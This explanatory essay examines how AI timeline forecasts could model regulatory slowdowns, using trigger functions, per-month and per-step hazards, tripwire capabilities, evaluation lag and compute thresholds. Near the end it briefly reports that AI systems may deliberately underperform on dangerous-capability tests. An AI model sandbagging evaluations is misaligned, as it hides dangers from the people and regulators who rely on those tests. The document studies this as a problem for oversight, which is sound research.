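# Modelling regulatory slowdown as a response to AI capability in timeline forecasts

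## How AI timeline forecasts usually leave policy out

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as being able to replace an AI company's programmers. Forecasters usually express it as a probability distribution over dates. More elaborate forecasts come from a timeline model, a set of equations for how computing power, research labour and better algorithms produce more capable systems.

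Governments could interfere with any of those inputs. A policy brake is a rule or government action that slows or stops AI development, such as a moratorium or a cap on the computing power a company may use for training. Forecasters can model it as a fixed delay or discount, or as a response that becomes more likely or stronger as AI becomes more capable, spreads through the economy or causes incidents. Timeline models grew out of a purely technical question, and forecasters usually choose the fixed version or leave the brake out.

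### From inputs to a date

The technical question was how much computing power it takes to match a human brain. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg estimated the brain's operations per second and when computers would reach that figure. In her 2020 "biological anchors" report, Ajeya Cotra estimated the computing power needed to train an AI system to match the brain, allowed for improving algorithms, and arrived at a median of 2050. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model added a feedback loop, in which AI automates part of the research that improves AI, and gave 2040. *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, traces this lineage and builds on it. The group also wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and its model is among the most detailed now in use.

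The model is built around effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a system multiplied by the efficiency of its software. If a new algorithm reaches the same ability with half the computing power, effective compute doubles. A run of the model starts from projections of computing power and human research labour. It adds the coding work that AI systems can already do, and converts the total into experiments and then into software improvements. How quickly it does so depends on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Software improvements raise effective compute, which makes AI more capable, and more capable AI does more of the next round's coding and research. The run produces the date on which capability passes each milestone.

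Forecasters can estimate only some of a model's parameters from data and have to guess the rest. They give each uncertain parameter a range and run the model many times with values drawn at random from those ranges (Monte Carlo simulation). If 30 per cent of the runs pass a milestone before 2029, the forecast probability of passing it by then is 30 per cent. The forecasters then adjust the result by hand for whatever they think the model omits.

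Forecasters must estimate how much capability a milestone requires. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) combine three ways of doing this. One extrapolates the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, and another extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. They prefer the third, which uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. A simplified version of this method has no term for policy. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the quantity (uplift − 1), and an uplift of 20 at full coding automation. That quantity must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

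### The index and the milestones

A model of this kind needs a unit of capability. Any single benchmark covers a narrow range of ability, so researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI trends, combined many. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes their method, which jointly estimates how able each AI system is and how hard each benchmark is. It uses item-response theory, which examiners use to put pupils who took different exams on one scale. The result is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch fixes the scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capability.

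Epoch's researchers found that estimated capability rose in a straight line over time, although their method does not use dates. That makes "points per year" a sensible measure of how fast capability rises. However, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that such an index is harder to interpret than one tied to something outside the tests. For example, a score of 160 does not correspond to any particular job that an AI can do.

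The AI Futures Project ties the index to its own model with the formula ECI = a + b × log(effective compute). Each tenfold increase in training compute therefore adds the same number of points, and software progress adds further points. In August 2026 the team put the current ECI at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year. The leading AI company's revenue had so far grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise.

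Three milestones recur in the group's forecasts. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is so good at all of AI research that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI matches or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of intellectual work.

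### The forecasts of 2026

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead each published a distribution for the Automated Coder in August 2026, after adjusting the model's output by hand.

| Forecaster | 10 per cent chance by | 50 per cent chance by | 90 per cent chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
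| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |

The three agree closely on the earliest plausible dates and differ by forty years on the latest.

Less than three months later the team brought its forecasts sharply forward. The main cause was a study of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, by the independent AI evaluator METR. Over 11 weeks, METR's researchers reviewed internal performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). They measured progress on AECI, an internal index that combines many tests into one score. They estimated that the yearly gain rose from about 15 points to about 29 after October 2025, a factor of 1.9 with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网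 reported in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026).

The direction of this result is more certain than its size, because every estimate of the factor is above 1 but the estimates vary widely. Other assumptions about how hard the tests are give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other laboratories lowers the estimate to 1.4. On a base of 15 points a year, that range runs from about 17 to 44 points. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace the reasoning in full.

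METR's researchers also guessed that AI itself accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is roughly 0.7, so Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even under the most aggressive of the August distributions, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was less than 4 per cent. When Lifland's team kept only the model runs that matched this speed-up, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028.

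All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and they put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. For the 2027 date, they assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". In the same post they call for an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement, so they are forecasting a course of events that they want companies and governments to prevent.

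### Assuming the brake away

The AI Futures Project explicitly adopted the practice of making its forecasts conditional in this way in August 2026, because it judged this more informative than trying to weigh up various possible slowdowns. Until then its position had been unclear. Its supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, while some of the authors assumed the opposite. The group's older and newer medians are therefore answers to slightly different questions.

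Converting a conditional forecast into an unconditional one requires three numbers: the chance of arrival by some date without a slowdown, the chance of arrival by that date with one, and the chance of a slowdown. A forecast that assumes no slowdown supplies only the first. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, recommends building forecasts around conditional questions so that decision-makers can see how timelines change under different strategies. That means publishing forecasts for several scenarios, and the November forecast covers only one.

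The condition that no slowdown occurs is also ambiguous if governments react to progress. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and that governments impose a slowdown in 60 per cent of the fast cases and 20 per cent of the slow ones. Of every hundred cases, 20 fast and 40 slow ones then have no slowdown. A forecaster who looked only at those 60 would find mostly slow progress, and would give a later date than one who kept all hundred cases and removed the slowdowns. The AI Futures Project evidently means the latter, since its August wording was "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible". The two readings give different dates only when the chance of a slowdown depends on progress, and readers can't see that difference in a forecast that never models the slowdown.

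### Multiplying by a fixed probability

Other forecasters do put a number on regulation. The clearest example, now mainly of historical interest, is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an essay contest entry by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023). They estimated the probability that AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They listed ten conditions, from the invention of suitable algorithms to the absence of a severe depression, gave each a probability assuming the others held, and multiplied the probabilities. One condition was "We avoid derailment by human regulation", at 70 per cent. The product of all ten was 0.4 per cent. Without the regulation factor it would have been just under 0.6 per cent, so the other nine conditions account for most of the low estimate.

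The forecasters' reasoning about regulation is better than a reader would guess from their single number. They cite technologies that societies held back after inventing them, including nuclear power, human cloning and human germline editing. They also expect the response to grow with the technology: "Conditional on AGI, we expect the odds of regulation to rise massively." In their account, people would fear for their jobs, there would be unrest, and governments would act, but on balance the economic benefits would probably still prevail. They then reduce all of this to one figure for one deadline. Because the 70 per cent averages over early and late responses, weak and strong ones, readers can't use it to work out the chance of a regulatory slowdown at a given level of capability.

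The figure also combines the chance of a slowdown with its length. Any delay that pushes arrival past 2043 counts as derailment. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected any success to come near the end of the period, so a fairly short delay could be enough to miss the deadline. In a forecast centred on 2030, the same delay would barely change the probability of arrival by 2043.

### Adding a fixed number of years

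The remaining method is to shift the forecast date. Lifland did this in December 2025, adjusting the model's median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032. The reasons were mainly possible mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data, and none involved regulation. But a forecaster who expects a moratorium can likewise add a year or two for it. A fixed delay would move every percentile by the same amount, whereas Lifland's adjustment moved the 90th percentile by 23 years, from 2062 to 2085.

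An invented example compares the three treatments. Capability is 0 today, the transformative level (the level the model forecasts a date for) is 30, and the pace is either 15 or 30 points a year. F(t) is the probability that development without a brake reaches the transformative level within t years.

| Treatment | Probability of arrival within t years | Result at 15 points a year | Result at 30 points a year |
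|---|---|---|---|
| No brake | F(t) | month 24 | month 12 |
| Fixed discount of 0.7 | 0.7 × F(t) | 70 per cent chance of month 24 | 70 per cent chance of month 12 |
| Fixed delay of one year | F(t − 1) | month 36 | month 24 |

Capability affects only F, so the 0.7 discount and the one-year delay stay the same however far AI has advanced. If progress stalled at 10 points, well short of anything transformative, the discount would still imply a 30 per cent chance that governments would intervene, even though AI had stopped improving. The fixed delay causes a different problem when the pace of progress changes. A one-year halt holds back 15 points of progress at the slower pace and 30 at the faster one, so a forecaster who doubles the pace without changing the delay also assumes that regulation holds back twice as much progress.

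A fixed figure of 70 per cent could still be the correct average over everything governments might do, given one deadline and one expected path. But the expected path changed repeatedly in 2026. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029 at the start of the year, mid-2028 by the time of the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and November 2027 by August. There is no particular reason to think a discount chosen for late 2029 would also be right for November 2027.

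Allyn-Feuer and Sanders recognized a version of this problem. In a note on their derailment estimates, they advise readers who expect transformative AI within five or ten years to reduce the estimates substantially, because a derailment only matters if it happens well before the technology arrives. They give no rule for how much to reduce them. It is not clear that the estimate for regulation should fall, because under a shorter timeline governments have less time to act but also encounter sooner the systems that might make them want to regulate.

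## What a trigger function is, and why the speed of progress matters to it

A trigger function gives the probability or strength of a regulatory slowdown at each value of an index variable, such as AI capability. A forecaster needs a model in which the chance of a slowdown depends on capability to work out whether faster progress makes a slowdown more or less likely.

### Index variable, function and response

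The index variable is the quantity that sets off the brake. It could be a capability score, the share of the economy that uses AI, or the number of serious incidents. Capability is the easiest to work with, because timeline models already calculate it. The function turns each value of the index variable into a chance of a brake or a degree of slowing. In the simplest version, its output is zero below a trigger level and constant above it. The response is which activity governments slow, by how much and for how long.

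The running example adds a trigger level to the invented example above, in which capability rises from 0 at 15 points a year and reaches the transformative level of 30 in month 24. The trigger level is 20, which capability reaches in month 16. Governments leave AI alone until then, and may impose a brake at any time in the eight months before capability reaches 30.

The brake factor measures the strength of the response as the fraction of the unbraked pace that remains, so 0 is a halt and 1 is no effect. Suppose governments impose a brake factor of 0.5 in month 20, when capability is 25. The remaining 5 points then take eight months instead of four, and the transformative level arrives in month 28. If governments lift the brake after four months, it arrives in month 26, two months later than with no brake. In general, a brake that ends before capability reaches the transformative level delays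 its arrival by the brake's duration multiplied by (1 − brake factor). A four-month halt therefore delays it by four months.

### How likely a brake is, and how strong

A forecaster who combines the probability and strength of a regulatory slowdown into one number loses information. A 10 per cent chance of a six-month halt and a certain six months at nine-tenths of the normal pace both cause an average delay of 0.6 months, or about 18 days. But the first usually causes no delay and occasionally causes one of six months, while the second always causes a delay of about 18 days.

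Governments can also act on AI without slowing its progress. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, added the accord to a model of competing AI companies and found that it doesn't slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speeding up. Its audits could make development safer, but its slowdown factor is 1, meaning the pace doesn't change. A forecaster who correctly predicted government action on advanced AI in 2026 would still have been wrong to add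 any delay for it.

### Rules for regulators and predictions about politics

Economists have designed rules that closely resemble trigger functions. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) describes a regulator who considers, at each level of research and development, whether to stop there. The index variable is the level that research has reached, not the date. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) recommends capping how fast developers may scale up a technology, and adjusting the cap as knowledge improves. It proves that such a cap gives the best worst-case guarantee when the regulator doesn't know how developers learn about the technology's dangers.

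Both works are about what a regulator should do, but a forecaster needs to know what governments will do, which can be very different. Suppose an ideal regulator would certainly halt development at level 20, and there is a 30 per cent chance that real governments adopt and enforce that rule. The forecaster's trigger function should then give 0.3 at level 20, rather than 1.

*Technology Speed Limits* also proves that, among the rules with the best worst-case guarantee, the adaptive cap is the only one a regulator can implement without committing in advance to keep it. Governments often abandon rules that have become inconvenient, so a rule that gives them no later reason to abandon it is more likely to last. This is a reason to expect the cap to last once adopted, but it is little evidence about whether a government would adopt it.

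### Brakes on deployment and brakes on development

The forecaster must also decide which activity regulation slows. Development means training and improving AI systems, and deployment means putting them to use. A ban on AI doctors restricts deployment, while a cap on the computing power for a training run restricts development.

The late-2022 forum post *Updating my AI timelines* and the discussion under it show how much depends on this choice. The forecaster expected regulation to delay transformative AI by 3 to 10 years, having earlier expected about 20, and gave a median date of 2047. The forecaster would have bet weakly on a date before 2039 if there were no coordinated delays, unrelated catastrophes or fundamental error in the outlook. The post defined transformative AI by its economic effect, as the first year in which the world economy grows by more than 30 per cent or an event of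 similar importance. Growth on that scale requires businesses almost everywhere to use AI, so restrictions on its use would delay the date almost by definition.

One commenter replied that such delays would hardly affect when AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. Most of the economy might still run without AI at that point, even if existing systems could in theory do the work. Another participant found this surprising, since a tax on graphics processors, the chips that run AI, would straightforwardly lengthen timelines. The commenter clarified that the claim covered only rules against broad deployment and replacing jobs. Regulating development would delay the danger, the commenter said, but such regulation would by default be "much harder to make happen".

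In the running example, suppose governments ban commercial use of AI for five years from the moment capability reaches 20. Capability still reaches 30 in month 24, because the companies continue to train new systems, but widespread use is delayed. Five years is a realistic delay. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the Astral Codex Ten blog, gives that figure for the regulatory delay to Waymo's driverless taxis. The essay attributes to regulation much of the chance that wide use will lag human-level AI by more than three years, and almost all of the chance that it will lag by more than ten. A forecast of economic growth should include the full delay, but most of it is irrelevant to a milestone such as the Automated Coder, which a company can reach by using AI internally.

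Development isn't fully separate from deployment, because AI companies pay for computing power with revenue and with money from investors who expect revenue. A long ban on deployment would probably reduce revenue and investment, and eventually slow development too. But that effect is indirect, so a forecaster should model it as a gradual slowdown rather than a five-year delay.

Even a brake on development may delay progress less than it seems. Participants in the 2022 discussion disagreed about how much a chip tax would achieve. One argued that a worldwide 100 per cent surtax would cause a delay of only months, because effective compute was doubling more than once a year. Such a tax halves the number of chips a budget can buy, which offsets one doubling, or less than a year of growth. Another participant thought there was a more than 10 per cent chance of controls that would cut the largest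 developers' effective compute by over 99 per cent. A 99 per cent cut offsets about 6.6 doublings, or between three and seven years of growth if compute doubles once or twice a year.

Both measures are one-off cuts. A one-off cut in computing power lowers capability by a fixed number of points, after which growth can resume at the old pace. In the running example, losing 5 points sets capability back four months if it grows by 15 points a year, and two months if it grows by 30. A brake factor describes such cuts badly because it is meant for measures that hold down the growth of computing power or research for as long as they last.

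### Hazard rates

Models usually represent the chance of a brake as a hazard rate. The brake hazard is the rate at which a brake arrives, given that none has arrived yet. Writers on AI risk more often use "hazard" for the rate at which a catastrophe arrives.

A hazard rate is not a probability, and it can exceed 1. If the brake hazard is 1 a year, the chance of a brake on any particular day is about 1 in 365. The chance of getting through a whole year without one is 364/365 multiplied by itself 365 times, or about 37 per cent. The chance of a brake within the year is therefore 63 per cent, even though the hazard is 1. For a constant hazard the general formula is

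P(no brake) = exp(−hazard × time)

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. When the hazard changes over time, the forecaster adds up the hazard of each short interval and puts the total, called the cumulative hazard, in place of the product. Adding up over ever shorter intervals is what the integral sign ∫ means.

The remaining choice is how the hazard depends on AI. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of catastrophic risk. A state risk comes from being in a certain situation, so it grows with the time humanity spends there. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid collision. A step risk comes from moving to a new situation, and its size generally doesn't depend on how long the move takes. According to the commentary *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom judges the state risk of waiting in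 a world without advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of creating it. This is a large part of why he considers fast progress in computer hardware undesirable.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, built an economic model of the distinction. They found that if the danger depends only on the level of technology, faster progress lowers the total risk or leaves it unchanged, because humanity spends less time at each dangerous level. In one worked example, a jump ten years ahead raises the chance of long-term survival by 0.7 percentage points, from about 65 per cent. If the danger comes from developing new technology, acceleration can raise the risk, lower it or make no difference. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the same distinction to AI catastrophe.

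Applying the distinction to policy brakes extends this work. The mathematics is the same because a brake, like a catastrophe, may or may not arrive before capability reaches a given level. But a catastrophe in these models is final, whereas a government can lift a brake and later impose another. The formulas therefore give only the chance of a first brake.

### The two formulas

A per-month hazard accumulates with time spent at a capability level. Write c for capability, λ(c) for the hazard at that level and g(c) for the pace. A short time dt adds λ(c) × dt to the cumulative hazard. In that time capability rises by dc = g(c) × dt, so dt = dc/g(c), and each small gain dc adds λ(c)/g(c) × dc. Adding up these contributions from today's level to some level C gives

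P(no brake before level C) = exp(−∫ λ(c)/g(c) dc)

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also substitute technology for time. This works as long as capability always rises, so that development passes through each level exactly once. The "per-month" hazard can be measured in any unit of time, provided the pace is measured in the same unit.

A per-step hazard accumulates with capability gained, however fast AI gains it. Write μ(c) for the hazard per point. A small gain dc adds μ(c) × dc whether it takes a day or a year, so

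P(no brake before level C) = exp(−∫ μ(c) dc)

The pace g cancels out. A per-step hazard of μ(c) is equivalent to a rate of μ(c) × g(c) per year, so doubling the pace doubles the yearly rate but halves the time for which it applies.

### The running example at different speeds

Suppose the per-month hazard is 1 a year above the trigger level of 20 and zero below it. If capability grows by 15 points a year, it takes two-thirds of a year to rise from 20 to 30, so the cumulative hazard is 0.67 and the chance of a brake is 1 − exp(−0.67), or 49 per cent. At 30 points a year, the same rise takes a third of a year and the chance falls to 28 per cent. A per-step hazard of 1/15 per point gives a cumulative hazard of 0.67 over the same 10 points at any pace, so the chance stays at 49 per cent.

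| Pace (points a year) | Time from level 20 to level 30 | Chance of a brake before level 30, per-month hazard of 1 a year | Chance of a brake before level 30, per-step hazard of 1/15 a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 16 months | 74 per cent | 49 per cent |
| 15 | 8 months | 49 per cent | 49 per cent |
| 30 | 4 months | 28 per cent | 49 per cent |
| 60 | 2 months | 15 per cent | 49 per cent |

The two hazards give the same result at a pace of 15 points a year, so a forecaster who has considered only that pace can't tell them apart. Their results differ once the pace changes. If the pace doubles, as in the table, the choice of hazard changes the chance of a brake by about 20 percentage points. METR's central estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic, a factor of 1.9, is close to that doubling.

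The example also shows that faster progress can make a brake come sooner and yet be less likely to come before capability reaches the transformative level. At 15 points a year, capability is only 15 after twelve months, which is below the trigger level, so there is no chance of a brake in the first year. At 30 points a year, capability passes the trigger level in month 8 and the transformative level of 30 in month 12. The chance of a brake within the year is then 28 per cent with the per-month hazard and 49 per cent with the per-step hazard. Doubling the pace therefore raises the chance of a brake in the first year. But the chance of a brake before level 30, which is what matters for a forecast of transformative AI, falls with the per-month hazard and stays the same with the per-step hazard.

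The chance of a brake could fall from 49 to 28 per cent even if governments weren't responding to capability. Suppose they act at random, with a hazard of one-third a year starting today, whatever AI can do. Development up to level 30 takes 24 months at the slower pace and 12 at the faster one, so the chances of a brake along the way are again 49 and 28 per cent. If progress stalls at level 10, however, the random hazard keeps accumulating until a brake is almost certain, while the trigger function stays at zero.

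The per-month and per-step hazards give different results if progress stalls above the trigger level. If progress stops at 25 for technical reasons, the chance of a brake under the per-month hazard rises to 96 per cent after three years at that level, because the systems that worry governments are still there. Under the per-step hazard it stays at 28 per cent, because AI gains no further points. Trammell and Aschenbrenner similarly find that permanent stagnation makes catastrophe inevitable if the danger depends on the level of technology.

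### Mixed hazards and reactions to speed itself

A forecaster can combine both kinds, which makes the cumulative hazard ∫ [λ(c)/g(c) + μ(c)] dc. Suppose each supplies half the hazard when progress runs at 15 points a year, with a per-month hazard of 0.5 a year and a per-step hazard of 1/30 a point. The chance of a brake is still 49 per cent at 15 points a year, and falls to 39 per cent at 30. It can't fall below 28 per cent however fast progress becomes, because the per-step hazard remains.

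Governments may also react to the speed of progress as such. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this in the case of catastrophe by multiplying the hazard by the pace raised to a power ζ (the Greek letter zeta). In the running example, let the brake hazard above level 20 be (g/15)^ζ a year, so that it equals 1 at the normal pace for any ζ. Doubling the pace then has these effects:

| ζ | Brake hazard at 30 points a year | Chance of a brake before level 30 |
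|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 a year | 28 per cent |
| 0.5 | 1.4 a year | 38 per cent |
| 1 | 2 a year | 49 per cent |
| 2 | 4 a year | 74 per cent |

Setting ζ to 0 gives the per-month hazard, and setting it to 1 gives the per-step hazard. When ζ is between 0 and 1, faster progress lowers the chance of a brake by less than the per-month formula implies. When ζ is above 1, faster progress raises the chance, which would be the right assumption if several startling advances in one month alarmed politicians more than the same advances spread over a year. A value below 1 would fit a legislature that can deal with only one AI controversy at a time and so leaves some advances without a response.

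Trammell and Aschenbrenner's own model of policy gives another reason why the pace of progress might matter. In it, a planner balancing consumption against safety accepts every new technology without restriction up to a certain level, and above that level gives up a growing share of consumption to reduce the danger. This policy is a trigger function with technology as the index variable. In the version where danger depends on the level of technology, a planner who expects faster growth is at least as strict at each level as one who expects slower growth, because a richer future is more worth protecting.

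However, it is of limited use in a timeline forecast. The planner chooses policy optimally, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that actual policy towards existential risk is far from optimal. The planner's restrictions also reduce consumption without slowing the growth of technology, so they would never delay a capability milestone. When presenting the paper at an economics conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) noted that their case for faster AI development has no bearing on how strictly to regulate deployment, holding development fixed.

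### Which political processes fit which hazard

A per-month hazard suits brakes triggered by chance events that can happen while dangerous systems exist. A criminal might use an AI model to attack a hospital, an employee might leak evidence of a concealed accident, or an automated system might fail and kill people. Each month of use brings another opportunity for such an event, even if no one releases a better system. Slow political work is similar, because a campaign or bill that begins when AI first alarms the public needs time to succeed, and faster progress leaves it less time before AI reaches the transformative level.

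Reactions to new advances are closer to a per-step hazard. With each major release, the public and politicians see AI do something it could not do before, and any of these demonstrations might lead to a moratorium. The clearest case would be a licensing system in which a regulator examines every new model. If each model is a similar advance on the last, the regulator has the same number of chances to refuse a licence between level 20 and level 30, however fast progress is. The hazard is also per-step for a government that will act at one definite level, if forecasters don't know what that level is, since each further point might be the one that reaches it.

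*Technology Speed Limits* makes a related distinction between what developers learn by scaling up a technology and what they learn by letting time pass. Governments presumably learn in both ways. The per-step hazard is the better approximation if they learn mainly from seeing what new systems can do, and the per-month hazard is better if they learn mainly from experience with existing systems. Many events depend on both a new step and the passage of time. For example, a new model may make a serious cyberattack possible, but months may pass before anyone carries one out.

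The per-step hazard becomes implausible at extreme speeds. At 600 points a year, capability would rise from 20 to 30 in about six days, and the formula would still give a 49 per cent chance that governments impose a brake in that time. No legislature and few regulators act that quickly. The per-step formula is reasonable only when governments have time between advances to notice one and decide how to respond.

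## Capability, deployment and incidents as the trigger variable

Every example so far has tied the slowdown to capability. But governments can respond only to what somebody has measured, and many voters care more about jobs and accidents than about test scores. A forecaster who ties the slowdown to deployment or incidents instead will have it start at a different time and probably affect a different activity.

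### Capability scores and tripwires

Outside researchers can usually run the benchmarks behind the ECI only after a company releases a model, so the public score trails the best existing system. Suppose the company in the running example releases each model three months after starting to use it internally. The public score then reaches the trigger level of 20 in month 19 instead of month 16, which leaves governments five months instead of eight before capability reaches 30. If capability grows by 30 points a year, they have one month instead of four.

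Companies can measure their own models earlier, but their results may differ from the public ones. IFP, a US policy institute, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's own benchmarks put its Mythos models on a new, higher trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up. A government that followed only the public index that summer would have seen no acceleration to react to.

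Scores also make it hard to judge how dangerous a model is, so AI companies' safety policies refer to particular abilities. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, uses the term "tripwire capabilities" for abilities that could cause a catastrophe unless the developer adds strong and possibly costly safeguards. In an "if-then commitment", a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model gains such an ability, and to delay deployment or development if necessary. Karnofsky discloses being married to the president of Anthropic, which has made such commitments.

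Karnofsky lists an AI ability only if it could plausibly cause harm and safeguards against it would be hard to build. It must also carry a substantial chance of more than $10 billion in damage, or a smaller but real chance of more than $100 billion. Of the six abilities that qualify, two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyberattacks, one concerns professional persuasion such as political campaigning, and one is the automation of AI research.

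Automated AI research matters most for timelines. Karnofsky's tripwire is AI that can do all the work of a leading company's main research teams at similar cost, or that by any means makes capability improve dramatically faster than in 2022–2024. The first version closely resembles the milestones that timeline models forecast. A slowdown triggered by this version can therefore delay only later milestones.

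Passing a tripwire leads to a slowdown only if safeguards are missing and someone enforces the delay, so the trigger function should give the probability that both conditions hold.

Sarma and colleagues are sceptical of automatic tripwires. AI has passed professional exams and quickly mastered benchmarks that researchers designed to last for years, but no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy, so a forecaster who expected any of them to trigger a regulatory slowdown would have been wrong. This is only weak evidence about Karnofsky's tripwires, because a model that passes an exam doesn't put anyone in danger. But it counts against assuming that governments will react to a test result just because it is impressive.

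### Tests that miss a dangerous ability

Someone also has to detect when a model has passed a tripwire. Karnofsky points out that most current tests, such as answering questions about biological weapons, are much easier than the dangerous task. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the tripwire, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. For models that pass the easy tests, Karnofsky proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that are practical to run. In one example, an AI would guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as producing a biological weapon. Such tests are difficult and expensive to run.

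Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of how late testers discover a danger. They rank tests by the severity of the danger each one can detect. If a system's true danger level is y, every test for a level above y comes back negative, and tests for lower levels detect the danger with some probability. The testers' estimate is the highest level at which any test detects danger. Write r(u) for the sensitivity of the tests at level u, meaning the rate of detection per unit of danger. For any level x below y,

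P(estimate is no higher than x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), adding up from x to y

This formula for the chance that no test detects anything between levels x and y has the same form as the formula for the chance that no brake arrives between two capability levels.

The formula gives two measures of failure, bias and lag. Bias is the average amount by which the estimate falls short of the true level. With a constant sensitivity of k, it settles at 1/k, so halving the sensitivity doubles the bias. Lag is how much further AI progresses after crossing a danger threshold before a test reveals the crossing. Bova and colleagues illustrate lag with a danger scale from 0 to 10, a threshold at 5, and AI that becomes one unit more dangerous at each step. They compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other.

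| Tests | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average lag when tests detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive at every level | close to zero | 0.5 steps |
| Less sensitive at every level | just under 10 per cent | 1.5 steps |
| Sensitive up to level 6, very weak above | about 10 per cent | just under 0.5 steps |
| Less sensitive up to level 6, very weak above | 40 per cent | 1.27 steps |
| Either set, with the threshold moved to where tests are very weak | over 80 per cent | about 1 step |

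The average lag can be misleading by itself. It is shorter in the fourth row than in the second only because the tests miss so many crossings altogether. The numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that real sensitivities are hard to work out from published evaluations. The numbers are also based on the assumption that tests never give false alarms, which could set off a brake below the trigger level.

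In the running example, suppose tests above level 20 have a sensitivity of 0.1 per point. The chance that no test has revealed the crossing by level 30 is exp(−1), or 37 per cent, and a brake that depends on a test result can't arrive in those cases. This chance doesn't depend on the pace of progress, so detection works like a per-step hazard. However, testers need time to build harder tests, and Bova and colleagues argue that competition between AI companies leaves them less time. If doubling the pace also halved the sensitivity, the chance of missing the crossing would rise to 61 per cent.

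The other obstacles they list include AI systems that deliberately underperform on tests, and staff who dismiss early warnings as false alarms because a deadline is near. In the second case, the test works but does not lead to a slowdown.

### Training compute as a legal substitute

Legislators have often avoided these problems by using training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, explains that developers can estimate this figure before training starts, which gives earlier warning than any test of a finished model could. Regulators can also verify the figure afterwards, and a high threshold spares universities and small companies.

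Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above a threshold of 10^25 operations. The notification rule, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman in *Art. 52 AI Act*, gives the developer at most two weeks to tell the European Commission after the model crosses that threshold or the developer learns that it will.

The threshold has applied since August 2025. According to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending regulation of July 2026 postponed some of the act's other duties but did not roll back any already in force. The Commission can change the figure. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to doing so, although experts and EU governments had urged an update.

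Compute thresholds have met more resistance in the United States. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill that used the same figure. The state adopted a narrower law with that figure in 2025, but it mainly requires transparency and doesn't slow development.

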